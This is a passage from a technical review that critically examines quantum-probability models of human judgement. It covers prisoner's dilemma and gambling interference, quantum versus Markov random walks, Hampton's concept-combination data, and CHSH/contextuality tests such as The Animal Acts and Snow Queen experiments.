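| Opponent defects, player defects | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
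| Opponent defects, player cooperates | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Opponent cooperates, player defects | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Opponent cooperates, player cooperates | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| **Player defects, total** | **0.81** | **0.65** | **0.73** | **0.57** |

The interference term for defection is 0.57 − 0.73 = −0.16. Most of the cancellation happens in the third row, where the player defects while expecting cooperation. The model uses two adjustable numbers to produce three rates, which differ from the 1992 rates (0.97, 0.84 and 0.63) but are in the same order.

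The matching classical model is a Markov process. It has the same four combinations and the same two influences, but it moves probabilities around instead of amplitudes. Let T be the matrix that turns the starting probabilities into the final ones. A player who doesn't know the opponent's move starts with an even mixture of the two known starting points, p_D and p_C, and

T(½p_D + ½p_C) = ½Tp_D + ½Tp_C

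The result is always the average of the rates in the two known cases, however strongly beliefs and actions are linked. An uneven mixture would give a weighted average that still lies between those rates. This proof is correct but assumes that T is the same whether or not the player knows the opponent's move. If people think differently when they lack a clear reason, as Tversky and Shafir proposed, or treat their own choice as evidence about the opponent's, T changes and the proof no longer applies.

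The table also shows that beliefs and actions in the model are practically unrelated at the moment of choice, although the model's psychological explanation suggests that they should be related. Among players who don't know the opponent's move, 81% of those who defect and 82% of those who cooperate believe that the opponent will defect. With no payoffs and γ = 1, beliefs and actions would match perfectly at this decision time, but with γ = 2.09 the state turns past the point where they match.

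The model also predicts, oddly, that a player who knows at the start that the opponent defected will end up believing, with probability 0.39, that the opponent cooperated. An experimenter could test this by asking players, immediately after they choose, what the opponent did.

The sign of γ matters too. Setting it to −2.09 swaps the two known rates and raises the unknown rate to 0.89, which is 0.16 above their average. The mathematics can therefore put the unknown rate above or below that average, and γ is positive only because of the assumption that beliefs follow actions.

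### Comparing models of gambling

Broekaert and colleagues fitted a related quantum-like model to their gambling data, along with a Markov model and a logistic model, which converts the estimated value of a gamble directly into a probability of accepting it. Each model had nine adjustable numbers to match 30 acceptance rates, and they fitted it separately to the cautious and the less cautious participants. They measured the mismatch with a statistic called G, for which lower is better:

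| Model | Less cautious | More cautious | Total G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-like | 18.96 | 23.23 | 42.19 |
| Markov | 70.96 | 52.77 | 123.73 |
| Logistic | 62.15 | 61.00 | 123.15 |

The number of parameters can't explain this large difference. With 30 rates and nine parameters, a correct model should give a G of about 21 in each group if all the choices are independent. The quantum-like model comes close to that in both groups.

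But both rival models treat not knowing the outcome as a mixture of winning and losing, so neither can predict an unknown rate outside the range of the known ones. Broekaert and colleagues had already found unknown rates outside that range, so they could expect both models to fail. They mention that a Markov model with noise between a person's state and their choice might succeed, but they didn't fit one. Their result favours interference over averaging, but not over a classical model in which people think differently when they don't know the outcome.

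A fairer comparison comes from experiments on dynamic inconsistency, in which people plan one choice and then make another. In a 2003 experiment by Rachel Barkan and Busemeyer, 100 people had to play a gamble once and could then choose whether to play it again. Before the first play, they planned what they would do after a win and after a loss. Then they saw the result and made the real choice. They did this twice for each of 16 test gambles.

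Busemeyer, Wang and Shiffrin compared two explanations of these data in 2015. In the reference-point model, based on prospect theory, people ignore the imagined first result when they plan but include the real one when they choose. In the quantum-like model, people are in a superposition of winning and losing when they plan, and interference between the two changes the planned choice. The reference-point model, though classical, can put the planned rate outside the range of the final rates, which the Markov model for the prisoner's dilemma could not do. The data still favoured the quantum-like model.

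Fisher, Larue and Schmidt (2025), in *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks*, repeated the comparison and added a third model, the priority heuristic. In this model, people compare the worst outcomes first, then the chances of those outcomes, then the best outcomes, and stop as soon as one difference is large enough. Each of the three models had four adjustable numbers for each person, including one for the tendency to repeat a planned choice.

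They compared the models by how probable each one made a person's choices, averaged over all the parameter values that seemed reasonable beforehand. A flexible model gets no credit for fitting well at a few lucky values if it fits badly at most others. The share of people for whom each model came out best was:

| Assumptions about parameters beforehand | Quantum-like | Reference point | Priority heuristic |
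|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately informed | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| Uninformed | 74% | 11% | 15% |

This is the strongest evidence for a quantum-like model of gambling. The quantum-like and reference-point models calculate the value of each gamble in the same way, so this calculation doesn't explain the difference. The result also hardly depends on the assumptions about parameters. However, all three models underestimated how much the rate of changed plans varied between gambles, which is the behaviour they were meant to explain.

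The quantum-like model also gives the same probability for "What will you do if you win?" and "What will you do if you lose?", because the planner is uncertain about the result either way. The reference-point model does too. If people's plans for winning and losing differ, both models are wrong, and a classical model in which people partly imagine the first result might do better. Fisher and colleagues didn't include such a model, and they analysed only the plan that matched the actual result of each trial.

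### Answering in the middle of a judgement

Interference should also appear when someone answers a question partway through making up their mind. Psychologists often model such judgements as a random walk. For example, a person's confidence might drift towards "left" or "right" as she watches moving dots and evidence comes in. In a Markov walk, she is at one definite level of confidence at every moment, even if nobody else knows which, whereas in a quantum walk her state is a superposition of levels.

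Suppose T₁ describes the first stretch of a Markov walk and T₂ the second, and M_k picks out the levels that count as answer k. If she answers after the first stretch, adding up the later results over all her possible answers gives

Σ_k T₂M_kT₁p = T₂T₁p

because the M_k together cover every level exactly once. On average, answering makes no difference to her later confidence.

In a quantum walk, giving an answer partway through can change the probabilities of a later answer. Suppose a state starts at "left" and turns 45 degrees towards "right" each second. After two seconds, "right" is certain. But if the person has to answer after one second, she says "left" or "right" with equal probability, and the state moves to the line for her answer. After another 45-degree turn, the probability of "right" is 0.5.

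In 2015, Peter Kvam, Timothy Pleskac, Shuli Yu and Busemeyer used a moving-dots task to test whether making a choice affects later confidence. Partway through, people either chose a direction or clicked a mouse button without choosing, so that both conditions involved a similar movement. They later rated their confidence. Ratings after a choice were less extreme and more accurate, and a quantum walk accounted for the data better than a Markov walk.

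The result counts against any classical walk in which answering reports the current level of confidence without changing how the walk continues. But people who have just chosen may feel that the work is done and pay less attention to the dots, and a classical walk that drifts more slowly after a choice would also produce less extreme ratings. The improvement in accuracy is harder to explain this way, since attending to less evidence shouldn't make people more accurate unless they were already overconfident.

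*Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (Humr and Canan, 2024) found an effect in the other direction. The 192 participants looked at pictures that an AI system had supposedly labelled. Some had to agree or disagree with the labels, and others only acknowledged them. All then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to leave such decisions to the system, and those who had judged the labels gave higher ratings. When Humr and Canan counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate, they found violations of the law of total probability at most of the seven response times they tested.

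People who have just agreed with advice may want to stay consistent, which would raise their ratings without any interference. Judging the labels also makes people look at them more closely than acknowledging them does. If an intermediate answer can either raise or lower later ratings, the direction of the change can support a quantum walk only if the model specifies that direction beforehand.

### Preferences that swing back and forth

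Quantum and Markov walks also differ in how uninterrupted judgements change over time. In Pothos and Busemeyer's model with payoffs alone, the Markov version moves steadily towards its final rate, while the quantum version oscillates. With μ = 0.51, the quantum version's probability of defecting rises from 0.5 to 0.90 and then falls back to 0.5. Pothos and Busemeyer matched the peak to about two seconds of deliberation, so the player would be undecided again after about four seconds. Since choice rates in short laboratory tasks rise steadily, they assumed that people decide before the first peak.

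In 2021 Kvam, Busemeyer and Pleskac looked directly for the oscillations. In two experiments, the average strength of people's preferences rose and fell over time. Making an early choice changed the later pattern, leaving preferences sometimes stronger and sometimes weaker than when no choice was made. To explain this, they combined the quantum and Markov walks in an "open system" model, in which the quantum part produces the oscillations and the Markov part makes them die away.

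Oscillation is a more distinctive prediction than a single raised or lowered rate, and the 2009 model had implied it long before these experiments. Oscillation rules out the usual Markov walk, in which confidence moves up or down one step at a time and settles towards a fixed distribution. But other Markov processes do oscillate. If attention tends to pass from price to quality to appearance and back to price, preferences will rise and fall with it, and swings in the group average will fade as people's cycles fall out of sync. Mixing quantum and Markov walks also gives the modeller more freedom than either alone. A test against a classical model of cycling attention would show whether the quantum part is needed.

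### Ratings for oneself and for friends

Wang and Busemeyer (2016), in *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements*, applied both models to question order. They showed 131 students 12 public service announcements and asked how effective each one was "to you" and "to your friends", on a scale from 1 to 9. They randomized the order of the two questions.

In both models, the person moves along 99 internal levels of effectiveness, 11 for each point on the scale. The first answer narrows the state to the 11 levels for that rating, and the person adjusts from there to answer the second question. The Markov model uses the same levels for both questions and changes only how the person moves between them. The two models have the same number of parameters, and Wang and Busemeyer report that the comparison strongly favoured the quantum walk.

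However, the quantum walk reproduced little of the order effect:

| | Observed average | Quantum walk |
|---|---|---|
| Self, when asked first | 4.64 | 4.36 |
| Friends, when asked second | 4.14 | 4.25 |
| Friends, when asked first | 3.88 | 4.21 |
| Self, when asked second | 4.11 | 4.29 |

Students rated the announcements 0.50 points more effective for themselves than for their friends when the question about themselves came first, but only 0.23 points when it came second. The quantum walk gives differences of 0.11 and 0.08, so it accounts for 0.03 of the 0.27-point change due to order. Its advantage over the Markov walk must come mostly from other features of the ratings, such as how closely each student's two answers agreed.

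Tull and Ozawa proved that some classical model can fit such a sequence of answers if each answer may change what happens next. Whether a simple one can is an empirical question that Wang and Busemeyer's comparison doesn't settle. In their Markov walk, the first answer changes where the person starts on the second question, but not how she moves from there. An obvious alternative would let the first answer also weaken the announcement's influence on the second answer, as it might if people lose interest after rating it once. This would add a single parameter and leave the second rating closer to the first. The averages did move that way, with ratings for oneself lower after a rating for friends (4.11 instead of 4.64) and ratings for friends higher after a rating for oneself (4.14 instead of 3.88). But the original Markov walk could produce the same shift, because it also starts the second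 judgement from the first answer. Only a fit to the full set of ratings could show whether the extra parameter helps.

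## Membership in combined concepts

Aerts and the Brussels group also use interference to explain how people decide whether an item belongs to a category. Most of their data come from experiments that the psychologist James Hampton published in 1988. Participants rated items from −3 to +3. A positive number meant that the item belonged to the category, a negative number that it didn't, and zero that they couldn't decide. They rated each item for two categories separately and for the two joined by "and" or "or". An item's membership weight is the share of its nonzero ratings that were positive, so it doesn't measure how strongly people felt.

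*A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Pisano and Sozzo, 2020) gives Hampton's membership weights for a razor: 0.63 as a weapon, 0.78 as a tool and 0.83 as a member of "weapons and tools". If "weapon" means the same thing alone and in the combination, everyone who accepts a razor as both must accept it as a weapon, so the combined weight can't exceed 0.63. It also can't fall below 0.63 + 0.78 − 1 = 0.41, because at least that share must have said yes to both. Hampton called a weight above the upper limit overextension, and the razor is overextended relative to both categories.

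Combinations with "or" also break the limits. An ashtray scored 0.70 as a home furnishing and 0.30 as furniture, but only 0.25 as "home furnishings or furniture". An olive scored 0.50 as a fruit and 0.10 as a vegetable, which should limit its score for "fruits or vegetables" to 0.60, but it scored 0.80.

The samples were small. The published weights for "and" include 0.0513 and 0.2821, which are 2/39 and 11/39, so about 40 people must have rated each item. The razor's excess of 0.20 is about twice its standard error. A painting counts as overextended because it scored 0.05 as a household appliance and 0.11 as "furniture and household appliances", a difference of two people.

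### The guppy effect

Hampton was following up on the guppy effect, a pattern in typicality judgements that Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith described in 1981. Osherson and Smith used it as evidence against fuzzy set theory, which gives each item a grade of membership between 0 and 1. The theory's usual rule for "and" takes the smaller of the two grades, so a guppy could never be a better example of a pet fish than of a pet.

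Typicality is different from membership. A guppy can be more typical of pet fish than of pets without contradiction, just as a very tall jockey can be short for a basketball player. But a guppy can't be a pet fish without being a pet. Hampton's results are harder to explain than the guppy effect because he found a similar pattern in judgements of membership.

### Adding two concepts together

In the model that Aerts proposed, a projector stands for the judgement that a particular item is a member of a concept, and the Born rule gives the item's membership weight. Aerts takes the two concept vectors to be perpendicular and gives them equal weights in the superposition that represents the combined concept. Squaring the projected superposition gives

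μ(A and B) = ½[μ(A) + μ(B)] + interference term

where μ is the membership weight. The interference term is a maximum size multiplied by cos θ. The maximum is either √(μ(A)μ(B)) or √((1 − μ(A))(1 − μ(B))), whichever is smaller. Both limits apply because the concept vectors are perpendicular: any overlap between their "yes" parts must cancel the overlap between their "no" parts, and neither overlap can exceed the product of the lengths involved.

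For the razor, the average of the two weights is 0.705 and the maximum interference is √(0.37 × 0.22) = 0.285. The model has to satisfy

0.705 + 0.285 cos θ = 0.83

so cos θ is 0.438 and θ is 64 degrees. Aerts and colleagues obtain the same angle and attribute the razor's overextension to constructive interference between "weapons" and "tools".

But θ comes from the 0.83 it is supposed to explain, and any weight from 0.42 to 0.99 would also have given an angle. The model excludes only weights below 0.42 and above 0.99, and classical probability already excludes nearly all of those below 0.42.

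The same superposition also represents "weapons or tools". With interference alone, only the choice of θ distinguishes "and" from "or", and the model has no rule for how θ should change when one word replaces the other.

### Mixing in ordinary logic

Interference alone can't account for some items that obey classical probability. A cave scored 0.28 as a building, 0.95 as a dwelling and 0.28 as "building and dwelling". The average of the first two scores is 0.62, and interference can lower it by at most 0.19, so the model can't go below 0.43.

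Aerts therefore added a second way of making the judgement. Besides treating "building and dwelling" as a new concept, a person can ask separately whether a cave is a building and whether it is a dwelling, and combine the answers logically. If the two answers are independent, the probability of two yeses is μ(A)μ(B). The state is now a superposition of these two ways of thinking. It lies in a Fock space, which physicists use for systems whose number of particles can vary. The one-particle part holds the new concept and the two-particle part holds the pair of separate judgements:

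μ(A and B) = m²μ(A)μ(B) + n²{½[μ(A) + μ(B)] + interference term}

The weights m² and n² add up to one. *Quantum Structure in Cognition, Origins, Developments, Successes and Expectations* (2015) describes them as the degree to which each process takes part. For "or", the logical part becomes μ(A) + μ(B) − μ(A)μ(B), the probability of at least one yes, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

The cave now fits with m² = 0.96 and no interference. The razor fits as before with m² = 0, but it also fits with m² = 0.25 and an angle of 34 degrees. Any m² up to 0.32 works with a suitable angle, so we can't tell from the rating how much of the judgement was logical. Hampton's list for sportswear and sports equipment has 24 items, so fitting it this way takes 48 adjustable numbers to match 24 combined weights.

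Measuring an item's membership in both the "and" and the "or" combination would help if m² and θ were the same in both. The difference between the two membership weights would determine m², and their sum would then determine the interference. A further rating, perhaps of the item's membership in "weapons that are not tools", could test the result, but only if the theory specified how negation changes θ.

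### Weights the model could not have fitted

The two-sector formulas do exclude some weights. This table compares the combined weights that classical probability allows with those that Aerts's formulas allow for any m² and θ:

| Item and combination | Separate weights | Classical range | Two-sector range | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razor, weapons and tools | 0.63, 0.78 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.42–0.99 | 0.83 |
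| Cave, building and dwelling | 0.28, 0.95 | 0.23–0.28 | 0.27–0.81 | 0.28 |
| Coffee table, furniture and household appliances | 1.00, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15–0.58 | 0.38 |
| Cuckoo, bird and pet | 1.00, 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.84 |
| Ashtray, home furnishings or furniture | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.70–1.00 | 0.04–0.96 | 0.25 |
| Olive, fruits or vegetables | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.08–0.55 | 0.80 |
| Sugar, spices or herbs | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

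The ashtray is a weak test, because the model could have matched almost any result. The cuckoo falls outside the range, but by only about two people out of 38. The olive is a more serious failure. Its "fruits or vegetables" weight is higher than the formulas allow, as are those of parsley, broccoli and root ginger, and chance is unlikely to explain all four.

The model predicts that an item with no membership in either concept has none in their combination. Both concept vectors project to zero for such an item, so every superposition of them does too, whatever the angle or the mixing weight. Sugar appears to contradict this prediction. It had no measured membership in "spices" or in "herbs", yet a fifth of participants accepted it as "spices or herbs". The samples were small, however, and a few people in a larger group would probably have called sugar a spice.

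*Quantum Structure in Cognition and the Foundations of Human Reasoning* (2014) asserts that a Fock-space model exists for Hampton's data. That can't be true of all the data if the model uses the formulas above. Aerts notes that weights of exactly 0 or 1 need separate treatment, but this exception doesn't apply to the olive, because neither of its separate weights is 0 or 1.

Aerts suggests that items like the olive and the almond are good members of "fruits or vegetables" because people are unsure which of the two they are. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by asking a separate group how unsure they are about each item. If the idea is right, their answers should predict which items score unusually high.

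### One geometry for a whole list

Aerts also built a model in which all the items on a list must share some of the same geometry. The items are now vectors, and the concepts are subspaces of an eight-dimensional space, with four dimensions for the logical combination and four for the new concept. The model uses only real numbers, so Hampton's data don't require complex ones.

Each list has two fixed angles. One separates the two original concepts in part of the space, and the other tilts the plane that represents the new concept. Aerts argues that the model is more than parameter fitting because the same plane has to work for every item in a list. For two of the lists, he found only a narrow range of angles that worked.

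The model could have failed here, because two items could have required incompatible angles. But the published angles seem to come from the items that were hardest to fit. A bicycle pump scored 1 as an instrument, 0.9 as a tool and 0.7 as "instruments or tools". With no tilt, the model can match these weights only if the squared cosine of the first angle is at least two-thirds. Aerts's angle for this list is 144.7356 degrees, whose squared cosine is two-thirds. A diving mask scored 1 as sportswear, 1 as sports equipment and 0.95 as either. These weights require a tilt of at least 12.92 degrees, and Aerts uses 12.95.

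Once the angles are set, each item still has eight coordinates, which must satisfy four equations, one for the length of the vector and three for the item's weights. With the angles Aerts chose for fruits and vegetables, the model could have fit any combined weight for the olive from 0 to 1. The weight is 0 if the olive's fruit and vegetable components lie in directions outside the new concept. It is 1 if those components lie in the logical part and the rest of the vector lies in a direction that belongs only to the new concept. The larger model can therefore fit the olive because it drops the restriction that the olive violated.

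Aerts and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism that their models follow from a general theory and aren't built ad hoc to fit data. The theory does supply the average and the form of the interference term, but not the angle for a razor or the coordinates of an olive. A fairer test would choose the angles using half of the items on a list, then predict the coordinates of the remaining items from attributes that other people had rated.

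### Averaging, with and without "not"

Aerts points out a pattern across items in Hampton's weights. Overextension for "and" and underextension for "or" both move the combined weight towards the average of the separate weights. People may be averaging their two impressions, as they seem to do in many other judgements. Averaging explains this pattern without a Hilbert space or any adjustable parameters.

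Averaging can't be the whole explanation. A dishwasher scored 1 as a machine and 0.025 as a vehicle. The average is 0.51, but nobody accepted the dishwasher as a "machine and vehicle". Some judgements must follow logic, and a classical model can allow for this by supposing that some people average while others answer the two questions separately. Aerts's own fit for the coffee table is such a mixture, with 45% logic, 55% averaging and no interference.

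Interference is needed for "and" only when a weight lies above the average or below the logical product. The razor's weight is 0.125 above its average, which is only about one and a half standard errors. *Modeling Concept Combinations in a Quantum-theoretic Framework* (2014) reports that mint scored 0.87 as a food, 0.81 as a plant and 0.90 as both, which is 0.06 above the average. A desk lamp and a television also score above their averages. Together, these cases suggest a real effect, but they don't show that interference causes it.

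The Brussels group later included negated concepts, such as "fruits that are not vegetables", and found deviations from classical probability that stayed much the same from item to item. Classical probability requires the expansion identity from the section on the Linda problem to hold:

μ(A and B) + μ(A and not B) − μ(A) = 0

If people instead average the two concepts' membership weights, and the weight for "not B" is one minus the weight for B, the two averages add up to μ(A) + ½, so the expression equals 0.5 for every item. In the Fock-space model, the logical part contributes nothing to this deviation and the averaging part contributes n²/2, so the deviation will be stable if n² is stable and the interference terms cancel.

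A deviation that stays the same across items is better evidence than a separate fit for each item, because choosing the angles separately doesn't explain why the deviation is stable. But it supports the averaging part of the model, not the interference. The model also allows n² to vary, so it could have fit deviations that differed from item to item.

### Noise and inherited attributes

The noise model from the section on the Linda problem also predicts a constant deviation, equal to the error rate. If people make more mistakes with combined categories, noise can raise some low weights. A dogsled, for instance, scored 0.18 as a machine, 0.93 as a vehicle and 0.28 as both. But noise pulls every weight towards one half, so it can't raise the razor's weight to 0.83. A uniform error rate also conflicts with the zeros in the data. Nobody accepted an elephant as "bird and pet", but about six people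 in 40 would have done so if 15% of answers were random mistakes.

Hampton's own explanation uses prototype theory, in which people judge membership by how closely an item resembles a typical member of the category. Hampton proposed that a combined concept inherits attributes from both of its parts and that people compare the item with this new prototype. An item with most of the combined attributes can count as a member even if it lacks some that matter to one part, which produces overextension. An item that lacks an essential attribute is still excluded. A dishwasher is clearly a machine, but it isn't a "machine and vehicle" because it doesn't carry anyone anywhere.

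This can also explain why the razor scored higher for the combination than for either part. The prototype of a weapon may include being made for fighting, which a razor is not. When people think of things that are both weapons and tools, they may drop that attribute and keep "sharp", "held in the hand" and "able to injure", all of which fit a razor. "Weapon" then means something slightly different in the combination, so ordinary probability no longer requires the combined weight to be below 0.63.

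Researchers can test attribute inheritance by asking one group to list the attributes of "weapons", "tools" and "weapons and tools", asking another group which of these a razor has, and predicting the razor's membership weight in the combined concept before anyone rates it. If they chose the attributes after seeing the results, attribute inheritance would be as flexible as a phase. The Brussels group has no comparable way to measure the razor's 64-degree phase in advance.

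## Bell tests on concept combinations

Aerts had to calculate the razor's phase from the same rating it was meant to explain. A Bell test avoids this problem because it doesn't require fitting a quantum-like model. In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a limit that a large class of classical models must obey, so data that exceed it rule out the whole class. Aerts and the Brussels group apply a version of his test to combined concepts.

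That version is called CHSH, after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published it in 1969. It uses four questions with two possible answers each. Questions A and A′ are about one thing, and B and B′ are about another. The experimenter asks one question about each thing at a time, so there are four possible pairs, or contexts: AB, AB′, A′B and A′B′.

### Where the limit of 2 comes from

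Score one answer to each question as +1 and the other as −1. The product of two answers is then +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. The correlation in a context, written E(AB) for the first pair, is the average of this product, or the share of matching answers minus the share of opposite ones. The CHSH value adds three correlations and subtracts the fourth:

E(A′B′) + E(A′B) + E(AB′) − E(AB)

Suppose every respondent has a settled answer to all four questions, whichever two the experimenter asks. For one respondent, the sum of products is

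A′B′ + A′B + AB′ − AB = A′(B + B′) + A(B′ − B)

If her answers to B and B′ match, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is zero and the second is 2 or −2. Her total is therefore always 2 or −2, so the average over any group of respondents must lie between −2 and 2. This limit holds for every joint distribution over the four questions, because it doesn't depend on how common each of the 16 possible sets of answers is.

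In 1982 Arthur Fine proved the converse. If each question has the same average in both of its contexts, and the CHSH value stays between −2 and 2 wherever the minus sign goes, some joint distribution fits the data.

### Why physicists keep the two sides apart

In physics, A and A′ are measurements of one particle's spin along two different directions, and B and B′ are measurements of a second particle's spin. Each measurement gives +1 or −1. For suitable directions, quantum theory predicts a CHSH value of up to 2√2 (about 2.83), and experiments have confirmed violations of the classical limit.

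The argument depends on the distance between the particles. Physicists can place them so far apart that not even light could travel from one side to the other in time for the direction chosen on one side to affect the result on the other. A violation then rules out any model in which the particles have predetermined results and no influence travels faster than light. It doesn't rule out every model with hidden states. David Bohm's 1952 version of quantum mechanics has hidden states and reproduces the quantum predictions by letting distant particles influence each other.

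Experimenters can also check for signalling, which occurs when the distribution of answers to one question changes with the question it is paired with. Without signalling, the share of +1 answers to A is the same whether A is paired with B or B′. According to *Classical versus quantum probability* (2018), signalling patterns appeared in all Bell experiments for the first 30 years. Quantum theory predicts no signalling, so physicists treated these patterns as technical faults and worked hard to remove them. No psychological theory gives a similar reason to expect people's answers to be free of signalling.

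### The Animal Acts

Aerts and Sozzo reported their test in 2011. They asked 81 friends and colleagues to choose good examples of "The Animal Acts". The animal was a horse or a bear (question A), or a tiger or a cat (A′). The act was a sound, either growls or whinnies (B), or snorts or meows (B′). In each context, participants chose one of four sentences, such as "The Horse Whinnies". All 81 answered in all four contexts. In the table, the first option in each question counts as +1:

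| Context | Matching answers | Opposite answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | Horse growls 4, bear whinnies 5 | Horse whinnies 51, bear growls 21 | −0.78 |
| A′B | Tiger growls 63, cat whinnies 4 | Tiger whinnies 7, cat growls 7 | 0.65 |
| AB′ | Horse snorts 48, bear meows 7 | Horse meows 2, bear snorts 24 | 0.36 |
| A′B′ | Tiger snorts 12, cat meows 54 | Tiger meows 7, cat snorts 8 | 0.63 |

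The CHSH value is 0.63 + 0.65 + 0.36 + 0.78 = 2.42, which is above the classical limit. Aerts and Sozzo concluded that the concepts *Animal* and *Acts* are entangled, by which they meant only that the correlations violate the limit.

They had also asked participants to choose the animals and the sounds separately. Pairing each person's separate choices gave a CHSH value of only 0.09. They took this as evidence that meaning and context are fundamental to how people build sentences. That is surely right, but few psychologists would have doubted it, and it doesn't require anything quantum-like.

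### Tigers growl and cats meow

The data contain a great deal of signalling. The last column shows how far the average answer moved on the scale from −1 to +1, which is twice the change in the share:

| Answer | Share in one context | Share in the other | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 68% with growls or whinnies | 62% with snorts or meows | 0.12 |
| Tiger | 86% with growls or whinnies | 23% with snorts or meows | 1.26 |
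| Growls | 31% with horse or bear | 86% with tiger or cat | 1.11 |
| Snorts | 89% with horse or bear | 25% with tiger or cat | 1.28 |

People choose the tiger when they can pair it with growling, and the cat when they can pair it with meowing, so their answers to A′ depend on the context. The limit doesn't apply here because its derivation assumes that a respondent gives the same answer to A′ in both contexts.

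A violation means little when there is signalling, as an extreme case shows. Suppose all 81 people had chosen the most popular sentence in each context: the horse whinnies, the tiger growls, the horse snorts and the cat meows. The correlations would be −1, 1, 1 and 1, giving a CHSH value of 4, which is the largest possible and well beyond what entangled particles can reach. Yet a list of the four contexts and the answer everybody gave in each would explain the results.

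### Contextuality-by-Default

Dzhafarov and Kujala (2014), in *Generalizing Bell-type and Leggett-Garg-type Inequalities to Systems with Signaling*, proposed a test that allows for signalling. It belongs to their theory of Contextuality-by-Default, which treats the answers to one question in two contexts as two different variables. They then work out how often those answers have to differ. The tiger's share fell from 86% to 23%, so at least 63% of the answers to that question must differ between its two contexts, which is half the change in the average.

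The earlier derivation limits how much this can add to the CHSH value. If a respondent's answers don't depend on context, her total is at most 2. Changing one answer in one context alters only one product, which raises the total by at most 2. So if answers differ between contexts only as often as the shares require, the CHSH value can't exceed 2 plus the total change in the averages.

Under this test, the data are contextual only if the CHSH value, with its minus sign placed wherever it makes that value largest, exceeds 2 by more than the total change in the averages. Contextuality here means that no single joint distribution can explain the answers in all contexts, and that signalling alone doesn't account for this failure.

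For The Animal Acts, the total change is 3.78, so the remainder is 2.42 − 3.78 = −1.36. This is 3.36 below the limit, so the data aren't contextual. In the extreme case where everyone agrees, the remainder is 4 − 6 = −2, so those data aren't contextual either.

### Five kinds of data without contextuality

In *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015) applied the test to The Animal Acts and four other kinds of data. The limit is 2 for four questions, 1 for three and 0 for two.

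When two questions are asked in both orders, the data are contextual if the correlation between the answers changes with the order by more than the total change in their averages. Dzhafarov and colleagues analysed 73 pairs of poll questions, and 67 fell below this limit. Five of the other six were compatible with no contextuality. The last exceeded the limit by 0.063, with a p-value of 0.008, but among 73 pairs there is about an even chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.01 by luck.

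The QQ equality explains most of this result. If the share of people giving different answers to the two questions is the same in both orders, the correlation between the answers is also the same, and the data can't be contextual. The projection model of question order therefore predicts that polls will show no contextuality. The Rose–Jackson poll isn't contextual either, although it violates the QQ equality. A lack of contextuality is thus no evidence against quantum-like models, since the QQ equality, their most successful prediction, implies it.

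The other data gave the same verdict:

- About 50 people in each of three groups looked at Schröder's staircase, a drawing that can seem to flip between two orientations, tilted at different angles. The result was 1.23 below the limit.
- Between 61 and 65 people interpreted each of 23 ambiguous word pairs, such as "apple chip", after seeing other words that hinted at one meaning or another. The results were 0.42 to 2.88 below the limit.
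- In seven laboratory experiments, usually with three participants each, people adjusted one shape to match another 1,000 to 2,000 times. These answers were positions and sizes, so Dzhafarov and colleagues had to choose cut-offs to divide them into two categories. They tried thousands of cut-offs for each experiment, and millions for some. None produced contextuality.

They proposed, as a working hypothesis, that human behaviour is never contextual. They thought this would be good news for psychology, because a limit on behaviour helps researchers predict it.

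### The Snow Queen

Two years later Dzhafarov helped refute the hypothesis. Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017), in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, reasoned that the correlations in earlier experiments had been too weak to outweigh the signalling, so they designed an experiment to push the CHSH value to 4.

Their 1,799 respondents, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, read a short description of four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story. Each respondent then chose one of two characters and one of two characteristics, and the choices had to fit the story. Each person saw only one context, because someone who met the same choice twice might repeat her earlier answer or deliberately vary it. These are the shares among respondents whose choices fitted:

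| Context | First permitted pair | Second permitted pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gerda, beautiful: 88.7% | Troll, unattractive: 11.3% |
| 2 | Gerda, kind: 84.1% | Troll, evil: 15.9% |
| 3 | Snow Queen, beautiful: 83.7% | Old Finn Woman, unattractive: 16.3% |
| 4 | Snow Queen, evil: 62.6% | Old Finn Woman, kind: 37.4% |

When "Gerda", "Snow Queen", "beautiful" and "kind" are scored as +1, the answers always match in the first three contexts and never match in the fourth, so the CHSH value is 4. The averages change by 1.55 in total, mostly because 84% of respondents chose "kind" in context 2 but only 37% did in context 4. Subtracting this change leaves 2.45, which is 0.452 above the limit of 2 (99.99% confidence interval 0.226 to 0.668). Just over 8% of respondents made choices that didn't fit the story. Including these respondents reduces the excess to 0.279 (0.008 to 0.506).

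Cervantes and Dzhafarov show that the instructions didn't guarantee this result. If each share in the table moved by seven percentage points in the right direction, the data would no longer be contextual. If the shares were random, the data would not be contextual about two-thirds of the time.

But the instructions fixed the CHSH value for people who followed them, so whether the data are contextual depends only on how popular each character is in each context. If everyone had chosen the most popular pair, exactly 2 would have remained and the data would not have been contextual. It is hard to see what we could learn from these differences in popularity about how people combine "Snow Queen" with "evil".

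### Advising Alice

*True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues, 2018) reports six more experiments, with 6,192 people recruited online. In "Meals", a fictional Alice wants a two-course meal with one high-calorie dish and one low-calorie dish. Each participant advised her on two of three courses: soup or salad, burger or beans, cake or coffee. The survey didn't accept two high-calorie dishes or two low-calorie ones.

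No fixed set of three choices can meet this requirement for every pair of courses, because with only two calorie levels, at least two of the three courses must have the same level. The three correlations are all −1, which gives a sum of 3. This exceeds the limit of 1 by 2, so the data are contextual if the averages change by less than 2 in total. In "Meals" they changed by 0.64, almost entirely because the share choosing cake differed by 31 percentage points depending on the other course.

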